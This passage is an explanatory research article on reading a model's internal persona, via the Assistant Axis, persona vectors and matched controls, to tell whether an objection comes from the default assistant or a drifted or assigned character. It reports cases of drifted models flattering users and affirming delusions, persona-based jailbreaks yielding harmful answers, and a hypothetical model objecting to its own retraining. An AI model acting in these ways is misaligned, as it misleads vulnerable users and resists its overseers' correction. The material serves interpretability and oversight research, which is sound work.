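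### What role-play leaves in place

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated arrangement than a line with the Assistant at one end and someone else at the other. The study used sparse autoencoder features to compare three kinds of speaker in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model: the default Assistant, four assigned personas, and characters in stories that the model wrote. The users in these examples were all expressing emotions.

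The assigned personas kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and from every persona, including a dog called Poppy. A feature that makes a speaker describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 98.9% of the personas' responses. Story characters mostly lacked such features.

Danilov and colleagues found that role-play also activated two features that seem to switch the model from speaking as a detached assistant to speaking from inside a character. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

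| Speaker | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Factory robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Characters in requested stories | 100% | 100% |

Turning these features down made a character sound like the Assistant again, often with an assistant's preamble before the performance. The researchers also built a direction from the Assistant to the personas, which is similar to the Assistant Axis but points the other way. Turning the features up moved the model along this direction towards the personas, and turning them down moved it back towards the Assistant.

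The most informative case is the English teacher, the persona closest to the Assistant in style. Feature 133 was active in fewer than half of her samples. Marta the safety inspector might well resemble her, which would make Marta's objections hard to tell apart from the Assistant's own. A reading far from the default may mean that the model has added a character to the Assistant, with much of the Assistant still active. This evidence comes from a small model and only four personas, although Danilov and colleagues report that their main findings also hold in Llama-3.1-8B.

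### Other languages and other models

The Assistant Axis changed little when Yoo and colleagues rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, chosen at random. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two of their own runs. Because they drew from the original lists, this doesn't show what would happen with very different roles.

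Changing the language mattered much more. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions and built a separate axis in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Random variation doesn't explain the Swahili result, because two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of 0.621 despite its large share of web text. A language model did all the translation and nobody checked it, so poor translations may account for some of the differences.

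The default Assistant also scored lower on the English axis in all 30 other languages than it did in English, and the drop was largest for languages with little web text. If the employee had written in Swahili, the default Assistant's refusal could look like role-play on the English axis.

It is less clear how far the results extend to other kinds of model. The three main models are *dense*, meaning every token passes through the whole network, whereas many newer models send each token through only part of it. None of the three was run as a *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers. Qwen can do this, but Lu and colleagues switched it off. With a reasoning model, they would have to decide whether to average over the working, the answer or both, and the speaker in the working might differ from the speaker in the answer.

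None of the three was a frontier model, even when the paper came out in January 2026. The later studies don't fill that gap, since Yoo and colleagues mainly used the same Qwen model and Danilov and colleagues used smaller ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, but a change in behaviour doesn't establish that those models have a similar axis. Building the axis requires access to a model's activations, so if the manufacturer's assistant runs on a closed model, only that model's developer can make the measurement.

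The method also assumes that closeness to the Assistant can be measured along a straight line, an assumption Lu and colleagues call "likely flawed". Some of what makes up the Assistant may have a more complicated shape in activation space, and some may be in the model's parameters without appearing in the activations. Even if the line is a good approximation, a reading along it will miss differences in other directions, as it did for Refusal B in the toy example.

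## Taking and calibrating a reading during an objection

To apply the Assistant Axis to the refusal over the safety report, someone has to record the model's activations while it refuses, project them onto the axis and decide what to compare the result with. The full procedure is extrapolated from methods published for other purposes, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared the Assistant Axis with a refusal direction but didn't score individual refusals on the axis. Lu and colleagues tracked Qwen's position on the axis during a conversation in which a user told it to play a broker of inside information. Qwen gave unethical answers at first. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, its projection on the axis returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of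 the repeated runs. This links refusal to a position on the axis, but Lu and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with those of any other persona.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also took readings inside Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracting directions for 171 emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The news site The Decoder reports that the "angry" direction became more active as the model worked through the harm in a user's request for help optimising engagement features for young, low-income big spenders. This is probably the closest published reading to one taken during an objection, but it measures an emotion that many characters could share, not a persona.

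### Who can take a reading

Anyone with suitable hardware can record activations from an open model, but only the developer can record them from a closed one. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demonstration that shows axis readings during a chat, but the readings apply only to the model in the demonstration.

If the manufacturer runs an open model, it doesn't need to have saved the activations at the time, because running the same text through the same model reproduces them almost exactly. The transcript has to be complete, including the system prompt and everything the employee wrote earlier.

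### Choosing the tokens

Suppose the assistant wrote, "I can't remove the adverse results, because readers would think the product is safer than the tests showed. I can add a summary that explains them in plain language." The assistant objects only in the first sentence. In the second, it offers ordinary help, which tends to score close to the Assistant.

Averaging the objecting tokens separately is better than averaging over the whole reply, which could hide an unusual objection. If 40 objecting tokens average −1.5 on the axis and 160 helpful tokens average +0.2, the whole reply averages −0.14, which looks unremarkable.

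Someone therefore has to mark where the objection starts and stops, ideally without knowing the scores. A rubric in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) could help. It distinguishes a flat refusal, a refusal that offers an alternative, and compliance with a disavowal, where the model produces the content but labels it as wrong or satirical. All three can contain an objection, but in different places.

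A short passage gives a noisier average than a long one, and Lu and colleagues built the axis from whole responses. Any comparison responses should therefore be cut to the same kind of passage as the objection.

Zhong and Li recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, at the first token of the response and as an average over the response, and used those from the last prompt token in their experiments. Danilov and colleagues looked at the word "I" in the model's output and at the tokens between turns. The advantage of a reading at the end of the prompt is that the refusal's wording can't affect it, because the model hasn't written any of the refusal yet.

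However, a reading there may reflect the prompt's literal wording. Danilov and colleagues tested for this by changing "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as" in their role prompts. They kept a feature between turns only if it stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each rewording. One could reword Marta's system prompt the same way and check that the score barely changes.

The same activations can then be projected onto the vectors for dramatic, sycophantic, subversive and conscientious. Evidence from a different problem suggests that several vectors work better than one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested ways to detect when further training was making a model misbehave. A single "evil" vector missed 3.7% of the harmful cases and raised false alarms in 25.5% of the harmless ones. A monitor that combined seven traits missed 1.8%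 and raised false alarms in 2.0%.

### How much of the score is topic

The user's latest message is a strong predictor of the score. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise what a text means, and fitted a formula to predict from each embedding where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The formula accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the replies' positions, but only 10% of the variation in how far each reply had moved from the one before.

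A raw score therefore partly measures the topic. If the employee's last message was about guilt, a low score on the refusal may show only that replies about guilt score low. The topic could also have changed the persona, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone. The messages came from conversations as different as coding help and therapy, so the prediction would probably be weaker among requests to alter safety reports, which are more alike.

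The messages could still explain the change in score from the previous reply, even though the latest message hardly predicts it, because the change depends on two messages and the formula used only one. Suppose topic alone determined the score, with replies about spreadsheets at 1 and replies about guilt at −1. If the employee switched from spreadsheets to guilt, the score would fall by 2, but the same message would cause no change if the previous one had also been about guilt. To use the change as evidence, one would have to give the default Assistant the same pair of messages and see whether its score falls as much.

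The harmfulness of a request is hard to separate from the model's refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direction for harmful requests with a direction for refusal in several models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest attainable value. Comparing refused and accepted requests would therefore mix up what the user asked for with how the model responded.

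Statistical corrections can't always repair this afterwards. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell three types of reasoning apart, and it was 100% accurate. When they removed the information about which dataset each question came from, how many answer options it had and how long the response was, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They concluded that the classifier had detected only the format.

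But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the differences between datasets also removed any differences between types of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the types differently. Similarly, if all of Marta's objections concerned safety reports and all of the default Assistant's concerned tax returns, no correction could show whether the score was measuring persona or topic. The same requests have to appear in every group from the start.

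### Whether refusals look like the Assistant

The wording of a refusal is the other main confound. Phrases such as "I can't help with that" are typical of trained assistants, so a model's activations might look Assistant-like whenever it writes one, even when it is playing Marta.

The evidence on this is indirect. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity of −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B. Similarities with a random direction were below 0.045 in absolute value. So refusing would, if anything, lower the score slightly. But they calculated the refusal direction from the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, before the model responded. Their result therefore applies to the state that leads to a refusal, and the wording of the refusal could still affect the score separately.

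Even a small cosine between the refusal direction and the axis can affect the reading if the activations move far enough. Suppose refusing shifts them by 10 units along the refusal direction. With a cosine of −0.118, their projection onto the axis changes by 10 × (−0.118) = −1.18. If the projections of default replies normally vary by about 1 unit, that change would be enough to make an ordinary refusal look like role-play.

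*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a much closer relationship between a role-play direction and a refusal direction, with cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.82 in two standard transformer models. The role-play direction came from role-play prompts wrapped around harmful requests, so it probably captured more than the character. The difference between the two results is a good reason to measure the overlap in the model being studied, using the same directions as the planned reading.

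Style in general has a modest effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the sets of directions that carry persona, style and topic. On a scale where 1 means that one set lies entirely within the other, persona overlapped with style by 0.182 and with topic by 0.097. Random sets would overlap by about 0.0016. Most, but not all, of what distinguishes personas is therefore separate from style.

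The reason for a refusal also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models represent "I don't know" refusals differently from safety refusals. Researchers studying the assistant's objection that readers would be misled should therefore compare it with other objections that give the same reason, not with a reply that it can't open a file.

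### Matched controls

The remedy for both confounds is a set of *matched controls*, made by putting the employee's request to the model again under known conditions.

| Control | Set-up | What a difference from the default objection would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Default objection | No assigned role; the model objects | (the baseline) |
| Character's objection | The model objects as Marta or another character | An effect of the speaker |
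| Instructed objection | The prompt asks for challenges but names no character | An effect of the instruction |
| Default compliance | No assigned role; the model does a similar but harmless task | An effect of objecting |

The first three controls use the same request, so the topic can't explain a difference between them. The fourth needs a nearly identical request that gives the model no reason to object. For example, the employee's request to remove "the three adverse results" could become a request to remove "the three duplicate results". Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". According to The Decoder, activation along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose went from 500 to 16,000 milligrams.

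If the default Assistant's objections score much higher than its compliant replies, refusal wording probably looks Assistant-like in that model. Having Marta carry out the harmless request would also help, because comparing her score when she complies with her score when she objects would show whether objecting shifts her activations as much as it shifts the default Assistant's.

A researcher can match the wording of the objections in two ways. The first is to let the model write many objections in each condition and keep those that resemble one another. Yoo and colleagues' rubric helps sort them because it labels refusing as an AI differently from refusing while staying in role. The second is to paste the same objection into every condition and record the activations as the model processes it. The wording is then identical, but the model didn't generate it and might never have done so as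 Marta. If both methods give similar results, wording is unlikely to explain them.

Using many requests makes the comparison more reliable, but some requests will score higher than others whichever persona is speaking. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a study of refusal, removes these differences by subtracting the average of each matched set. Suppose the default Assistant scores 4 when it objects to altering the safety report and 1 when it objects to backdating an invoice, while Marta scores 3 and 0. Marta's first objection scores higher than the Assistant's second, even though the Assistant scores higher on each request. The averages for the two requests are 3.5 and 0.5, so after subtraction the Assistant scores +0.5 both times and Marta −0.5 both times. The study also estimates its directions from half of the scenes and plots only the other half, so no scene is scored with a direction it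 helped to define.

*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing any classifier of activations with the best classifier built from surface features alone. If a text-only classifier can tell Marta's objections from the Assistant's as well as the axis can, the reading adds little information beyond the text.

### Calibrating the score

The projection is in arbitrary units, so it needs a scale. The simplest is

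z = (x − m) / s

where x is the projection of the objection, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the default objections to the same request. A z of −2 means that the objection lies two standard deviations below the default average, on the side of role-play.

Published reference values are not a good substitute for controls. Lu and colleagues calculated percentiles from 912,000 responses by the default Assistant and hundreds of characters answering general questions, so a percentile depends on which characters they chose. Yoo and colleagues also found that such values do not carry over between languages, so if the employee wrote in Swahili, the controls should be in Swahili.

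Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a measurement like this needs the same checks as a laboratory scale. One is a *null test*, which compares two batches from the same source and should show no difference. Kaplan says that no null test has been reported for any of the published methods for monitoring traits inside a model. For objections, the test would check that two batches from the default Assistant have average scores that agree. Kaplan also uses known doses, which here could be a series of prompts for an increasingly theatrical character, with scores expected to fall steadily across the series.

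Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit in the statistics, because answers to different phrasings of one question resemble each other. Similarly, a hundred objections to altering the same report provide less evidence than a hundred objections to different requests. If the test finds no difference between Marta's average and the Assistant's, the write-up should state how large a difference the test could have missed.

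One of Kaplan's experiments suggests why a reading might be useful. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with an increasing share of harmful examples. Internal trait readings moved steadily as the share rose, but the model's answers were no worse than after training on correct advice until the share reached 90%. A model's internal state can evidently change with little sign of it in the text. With reasoning switched off, the answers changed steadily too, so the controls should also use the same reasoning setting as the original objection.

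### From a score to a probability

Even a well-calibrated score is only indirect evidence of who is speaking. To interpret it, we compare how likely that score would be from each of the two candidate speakers. The ratio of these likelihoods is the *likelihood ratio*.

Take some invented numbers. The scores for each speaker follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Default objections average 0, objections from a theatrical character average −2.0, and objections from a compliance reviewer, a role much like Marta's, average −0.3. For two speakers A and B with averages a and b, the likelihood ratio for a score z is

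exp( [ (z − b)² − (z − a)² ] / 2 )

Suppose the refusal scores +0.3. That is 0.3 from the default average and 2.3 from the theatrical character's, so the ratio is exp((5.29 − 0.09) / 2) = exp(2.6), or about 13.5 to 1 in favour of the default. The reviewer's average is 0.6 from the score, so the ratio of the default to the reviewer is exp((0.36 − 0.09) / 2), or about 1.1 to 1.

If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, a ratio of r to 1 gives a probability of r / (r + 1):

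| Score | Default or theatrical character? | Default or reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 93% default | 53% default |
| −1.2 | 40% default | 42% default |

The first score almost rules out the theatrical character but doesn't help distinguish the Assistant from the reviewer. A score of −1.2 is only weak evidence about any of the three. If they start out equally likely, the probabilities after that score are 26% for the Assistant, 39% for the theatrical character and 35% for the reviewer.

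The starting probability can matter more than the score. If nine out of ten of the manufacturer's assistants run with the reviewer's prompt and the rest with none, the probability of the default persona is 10% before the reading. A score of +0.3 raises it only to about 11%. Anyone who can record the activations can usually also read the system prompt, which would be much better evidence in this case.

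The calculation also covers only the speakers on the list. A score of −6 would favour the theatrical character over the default by about 22,000 to 1, but it is also four standard deviations below the theatrical average. The sensible conclusion would be that a speaker not on the list is talking or that the measurement has gone wrong.

Readings from trait vectors can also help identify the speaker. If the refusal also had a low "dramatic" score, and that score was five times as likely from the default Assistant as from the theatrical character, one could multiply 13.5 by 5, but only if the two scores vary independently for a given speaker. In Qwen, the "dramatic" vector points away from the Assistant, so the two readings probably share some evidence, and multiplying them would overstate the case for the default Assistant.

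Averaging readings from objections to 100 independent requests reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, which makes the gap of 0.3 between the Assistant and the reviewer easy to detect. The manufacturer could then find out which of the two usually objects in its system, but it still couldn't tell which one refused to alter this particular report.

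## Objections after a conversation has drifted

The system prompt shows whether the manufacturer told its assistant to be Marta, but it doesn't show drift, because nobody asked the model to change. A persona vector reading might therefore be most useful for an objection that comes late in a long conversation. But it is also hardest to interpret then if the model is objecting to its own treatment, because talking about itself is one of the things that makes a model drift.

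### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about the user's problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain they made up five users, such as a perfectionist graduate student who uses the model late at night when no therapist is available. A language model wrote 20 topics for each user, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. Another language model played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt.

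The researchers used three different models to simulate the user, in case one behaved unusually. For each turn, they averaged the replies' activations across conversations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed in the default Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted well below it. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, though Llama drifted most when discussing AI. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice.

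Lu and colleagues also grouped the user messages that came just before especially high or low readings. Low readings followed emotional disclosures, requests for a specific author's voice, pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings, and demands that it describe its experiences. High readings followed well-defined tasks, technical questions, editing requests, and practical how-to questions.

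The latest message predicts the next reading well, so some of the apparent drift may come from users' messages growing more personal over time rather than from a change that builds up inside the model. The simulated users may also have produced more drift than real users would. They were told that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior", although people checked that the transcripts looked natural.

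### From hedging to agreement

In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a user tries to convince Qwen that it is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, saying that it isn't aware in the way the user is but isn't just matching patterns either. As the user keeps pushing, the persona-vector reading falls. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen replies that the user isn't losing touch with reality, and later calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

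In two similar conversations, Qwen promised lasting companionship to a user who had decided never to talk to anyone else, and Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind.

In all three cases, the drifted model failed to object when it should have. Lu and colleagues attribute Qwen's answers about consciousness to sycophancy, not to serious thought about its own nature. If the same user had asked Qwen whether it minded being retrained, it might well have said yes. Its developer could mistake this agreement with the user for an objection. A high reading on the sycophancy vector would support the sycophancy explanation.

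To test whether the drift was responsible, the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages while applying *activation capping*. This is a form of steering that acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. It changes each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is a threshold. If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ, without changing the part of h at right angles to v. The cap is therefore a lower limit on the projection, although its name suggests an upper one.

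In the toy model from earlier, v is (0.6, −0.8). With τ = 0.4, the default mean (5, 2) has a projection of 1.4, which is above the threshold, so capping doesn't change it. The role-play mean (2, 6) has a projection of −3.6, which is 4 below the threshold, so capping moves it to (2, 6) + 4 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4.4, 2.8). Its projection is now 0.4. Ordinary steering would have moved both points by the same amount.

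Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which they report is close to the default Assistant's average projection. Capping worked well only when applied to several layers at once, so they used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. They tried many settings and chose the ones that did best on these same tests, so the 60% figure may be slightly optimistic.

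With capping, Qwen discussed its possible consciousness more cautiously and stopped encouraging the user's delusions. Position on the axis therefore seems to affect whether the model pushes back. However, a real user might have responded differently to the more cautious answers, which the replay couldn't capture.

### Distance and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a model that is far from the Assistant is more likely to do harm. In the first turn of each conversation, they gave the model one of their 275 roles and an unrelated question. In the second turn, they asked a harmful question, such as how to run a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 first turns with each of 440 harmful questions.

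The further the first answer was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. Conversations that began close to the Assistant persona very rarely led to harmful answers.

Conversations that began far from the Assistant were much less predictable. For example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, though both were about as far from the Assistant. A low reading during an objection therefore doesn't mean the speaker is dangerous or insincere, since a very scrupulous character might also score low. The experiment used assigned roles, so it doesn't show how harmful a model becomes when it drifts without being told to.

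### Drift in long coding sessions

The conversations above lasted at most a few dozen turns. *ContextEcho* examines sessions in which a coding agent edits files and runs tools for hours, in one case for 9,643 steps. Apart from one small experiment, it measures behaviour, not activations.

The researchers copied the context of that session at 12 points and gave each copy to 23 models with an unrelated question, such as what their favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so the question couldn't affect the session. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. "I don't have personal preferences" would score 3, and enthusiastically naming Python would score 0. For comparison, the models also answered after filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

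The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. It appeared mainly on questions that invite a personal answer. It was small on questions such as "Who are you?" and almost absent on factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" The models mostly still identified as AIs but spoke more freely about their tastes.

This drift doesn't appear to build up gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same gap by step 25. In a larger study of 57 sessions, shuffled text from the real session or text from an unrelated session had about the same effect. The models seem to respond more to the kind of text in their context than to the history of a particular session.

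The size of the effect is uncertain. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a transcript that Claude had written, so most were reacting to another model's style. In the larger study, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was +0.17 according to the main judge but −0.12 according to a GPT judge. Drift can also be hard to see on this scale. Claude Opus 4.1 appeared not to drift, but it scored only 0.88 for assistant style after filler, so its score had little room to fall. The gap also varies widely among newer models, with 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

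*ContextEcho* also tested two events that might restore the default persona. One is *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to save space. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. If the employee's assistant had drifted in this way, compaction probably wouldn't restore its default persona.

The other was an *anchor*, a short inserted exchange that reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and then demonstrates a terse answer format. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any structured interruption produces part of the effect. Giving the reminder twice without the demonstration raised the score slightly more than the anchor did, to 2.99.

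But the anchor is a reminder telling the model it has no preferences, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that deny having them. The high scores may therefore show only that the model followed the reminder. If someone inserted the same reminder before asking a model about its retraining and the model stopped objecting, we would learn little about which persona had objected before.

The only experiment that measured activations used Qwen 3 32B. The model's reading on the Assistant Axis was lower after part of a coding session than with no context. The researchers then steered it back towards the Assistant at four strengths, including zero. Adding the axis to the activations necessarily raised the reading, but the style score fell by 0.24. They steered at only one layer and didn't check whether the answers remained fluent, so this isn't strong evidence against the axis. It suggests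 that an assistant's style and its position on the axis don't always change together.

### When a model objects to its own treatment

Suppose the employee's conversation turns to the assistant itself, and the assistant objects to being retrained to be more obedient. The persona vector reading for this objection is two standard deviations below the average for the default persona's objections to altering the safety report.

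A low reading for the default Assistant persona may mean that the conversation has drawn out another persona, and that this persona is objecting. Or the default Assistant may still be speaking, with a low reading because the subject is its own workings and experiences. Both explanations predict the same score, and both can be partly true, since talk about a model's inner life may make certain personas more likely to appear.

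An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin makes it more plausible that subject matter affects the reading. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues' work in which Qwen takes on a persona called Aura, and applied capping only while Qwen was writing. Its replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but while it was reading the user's messages, its position was about the same with and without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user then, so a low reading doesn't always describe the model's own persona. However, their evidence comes from one conversation, and it may not apply to objections, which are text the model writes.

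The obvious test is to vary the subject and the conversation separately. These invented readings use the scale from the calibration example, where 0 is the default average for objecting to the altered report:

| Earlier conversation | Objects to altering the report | Objects to its own retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.5 |
| Long talk about AI consciousness | −0.4 | −2.0 |

Here the subject lowers the score by about 1.5 even in a fresh conversation, and the long conversation lowers it by only another 0.5, so most of the low score would come from the subject. If the objection to retraining scored −0.2 in a fresh conversation and the objection to altering the report scored −1.8 late in a long one, the conversation would be the main cause, which would fit drift much better.

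Even the first pattern wouldn't rule out another persona. The coding sessions suggest that a model's manner can change almost at once, so a question about retraining might bring out a different character in a fresh conversation too. One way to check is to copy the conversation just after the objection, as in *ContextEcho*, and change the subject in the copy. For example, the employee could make a false claim about a spreadsheet. A sycophantic persona would probably agree, while the default Assistant should correct it.

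If the model agrees, that is fairly good evidence that the persona has changed. If it makes a correction, that is weaker evidence that the persona hasn't changed, because an ordinary question can bring the Assistant back. Requests for explanations did this when Qwen was playing the broker of inside information.

Another test is to ask the model the question about retraining again with capping on. If it still objects for the same reasons, the objection probably doesn't depend on having left the Assistant's usual range. If it stops objecting, the result is ambiguous, because capping might have removed a drifted persona or made the Assistant more guarded about itself. The test should also include the request to alter the safety report, to check that the capped model can still object to something.

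One could also estimate how much the subject lowers the score just by overlapping with the axis. Danilov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they turned features up and down, since a feature can shift a reading just by pointing partly along the direction being measured. They estimated this effect with randomly chosen features and subtracted it. They also treat their direction from the Assistant to its personas only as a measuring scale, and don't claim it is the one true direction for the Assistant.

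These tests assume that the default Assistant has a settled attitude to being retrained, but it may not have one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that developers never defined the Assistant coherently, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Training probably gives the Assistant a fairly consistent response to doctored safety reports. Its response to its own retraining could depend much more on how someone asks, as Claude's descriptions of itself did in Eleos's interviews. The default Assistant might then object to retraining in one fresh conversation and accept it in another, and a perfect persona vector reading would identify the default Assistant as the speaker both times.

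## Objections voiced in an assigned role

A system prompt can show that the manufacturer told the assistant to be Marta, but not how much of the default Assistant remains in what she says, or whether the model would maintain her objection if questioned. Recent role-play experiments are relevant to both questions, although none were designed to study objections.

### Pirates and compliance reviewers

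If the manufacturer had told the assistant to play a pirate, its refusal to doctor the report should measure as far from the default persona, since Lu and colleagues found that the pirate was among the five roles least similar to Qwen's default Assistant.

A compliance reviewer is much harder to detect because checking documents and politely explaining what is wrong with them is also a large part of an assistant's work. The Assistant Axis adds to the problem because its role average excludes responses in which the model still identifies as an AI, and the model usually does so in roles close to the Assistant. The axis therefore separates the Assistant from bards and ghosts, but it may give a reviewer almost the same score as the default, as in the calibration example.

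One could instead build a direction for Marta alone by subtracting her mean activation from the default mean on the same questions. In the toy model, the default mean is (5, 2). If Marta's is (5.8, 2.6), both project to 1.4 on u = (0.6, −0.8), so that axis doesn't separate them. Their difference is (−0.8, −0.6), a unit vector perpendicular to u. Along this new direction, the default projects to −5.2 and Marta to −6.2. The direction might still reflect the presence of a system prompt more than Marta's character, so it would need testing on new questions and against a prompt of similar length that doesn't name anyone.

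An objection can also be informative because it doesn't suit the role. If the manufacturer had cast the model as a crooked plant manager and it still refused to remove the results, the role would not explain the refusal. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a benchmark about models' failure to play villains, tells the model that it is an expert actor and supplies a character profile and a scene, which helps separate poor acting from a refusal to engage with the material. The same precaution would be useful here, because without those details the refusal might only mean that the prompt gave the model too little to work with.

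### The information broker

The published case closest to an objection in an assigned role is probably Lu and colleagues' conversation in which Qwen played a broker of inside information. Qwen's reading on the axis fell as it began to comply with unethical requests, and again when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent. The reading rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After these explanations had brought the reading back to the Assistant's range, Qwen refused in half of the runs to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

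When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with activation capping, the initial drop disappeared. Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or steered the user towards ethical alternatives. Both results fit the idea that the default Assistant returned and objected. The capping result is better evidence because the researchers changed the activations directly and kept the user's messages the same.

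But by the time Qwen refused, the context had changed along with the reading. It now contained several harmless explanations, and Qwen was being asked about a different crime. Qwen might have refused to discuss fake passports half the time even at the start. Asking about them straight after the role instruction would have tested this.

The runs that ended in compliance are also a problem. If every run shared the same conversation up to the passport question, the reading just before the question was the same whether Qwen went on to refuse or comply. That reading could show that a refusal had become more likely, but not why Qwen refused in one run and complied in another. A reading taken during the answer might differ between runs, but the content of the answer could cause that difference.

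The refusals might even have been the broker's own. He could turn down the passport request because he doesn't deal in forged documents. Attributing the refusals to the Assistant would require the matched controls described earlier, including some refusals in the broker's own voice.

### What a role keeps from the Assistant

Qwen's reading returned to the Assistant's range while the broker's instructions were still in the model's context. Danilov and colleagues found that roles keep many of the Assistant's features, which could explain the return.

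One experiment compared the Assistant and its four roles with story characters in Gemma-3-4B-IT. It used 100 everyday messages, each rewritten for every combination of 25 emotions and three targets (the model, the user or somebody else). This gave 7,500 samples for the Assistant and for each role. The experiment also used 5,000 stories.

They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguished the three kinds of speaker. They kept a feature only if it was active often enough at the tokens between turns or at the words "you" and "I", and dropped features that were about equally common everywhere. After the rewording test described earlier, they steered with each remaining feature and kept those with a consistent effect on the text. This cut the number of features from tens of thousands to 108 in an early layer, 225 in a middle layer and 196 in a late layer.

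The Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of these features with the roles at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. By the middle layer, the stories no longer had the features that push other speakers towards the Assistant's traits or identity.

If this holds for larger models, the way the employee asks for Marta matters. An objection the model makes as Marta probably draws on much of the Assistant's machinery, while one Marta makes in a story the employee requested may draw on much less. But the difference could arise partly because a story has no user to help. A feature for comforting the user would be of little use there, even if the model represented the character's values in the same way in both cases.

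Danilov and colleagues found that a role's closeness to the Assistant depends on how it is measured. The English teacher was the closest role in style and subject matter, but the factory robot had the strongest core of Assistant features. A compliance reviewer might resemble the Assistant in both respects, or only in style and subject matter.

Danilov and colleagues use the name *Immersive Simulation Mode* for two features that seem to switch the model from detached to immersed speech. These features can also become active when nobody has assigned a role. When Gemma had no role, one of them was rarely active overall, but it was active in 23% of samples in which the user expressed stress and 16.2% of those in which the user expressed anger. In some of these samples, the Assistant wrote theatrically and added stage directions. An employee who is furious about a deadline might therefore get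 an objection with internal activations that resemble role-play, even though the system prompt contains no character.

One experiment tracked Gemma's feature and a corresponding feature in Llama-3.1-8B over ten-turn conversations that started from 12 emotional and 12 neutral opening messages. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first turn, while Llama's started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. Both features were at most negligibly active in the neutral conversations.

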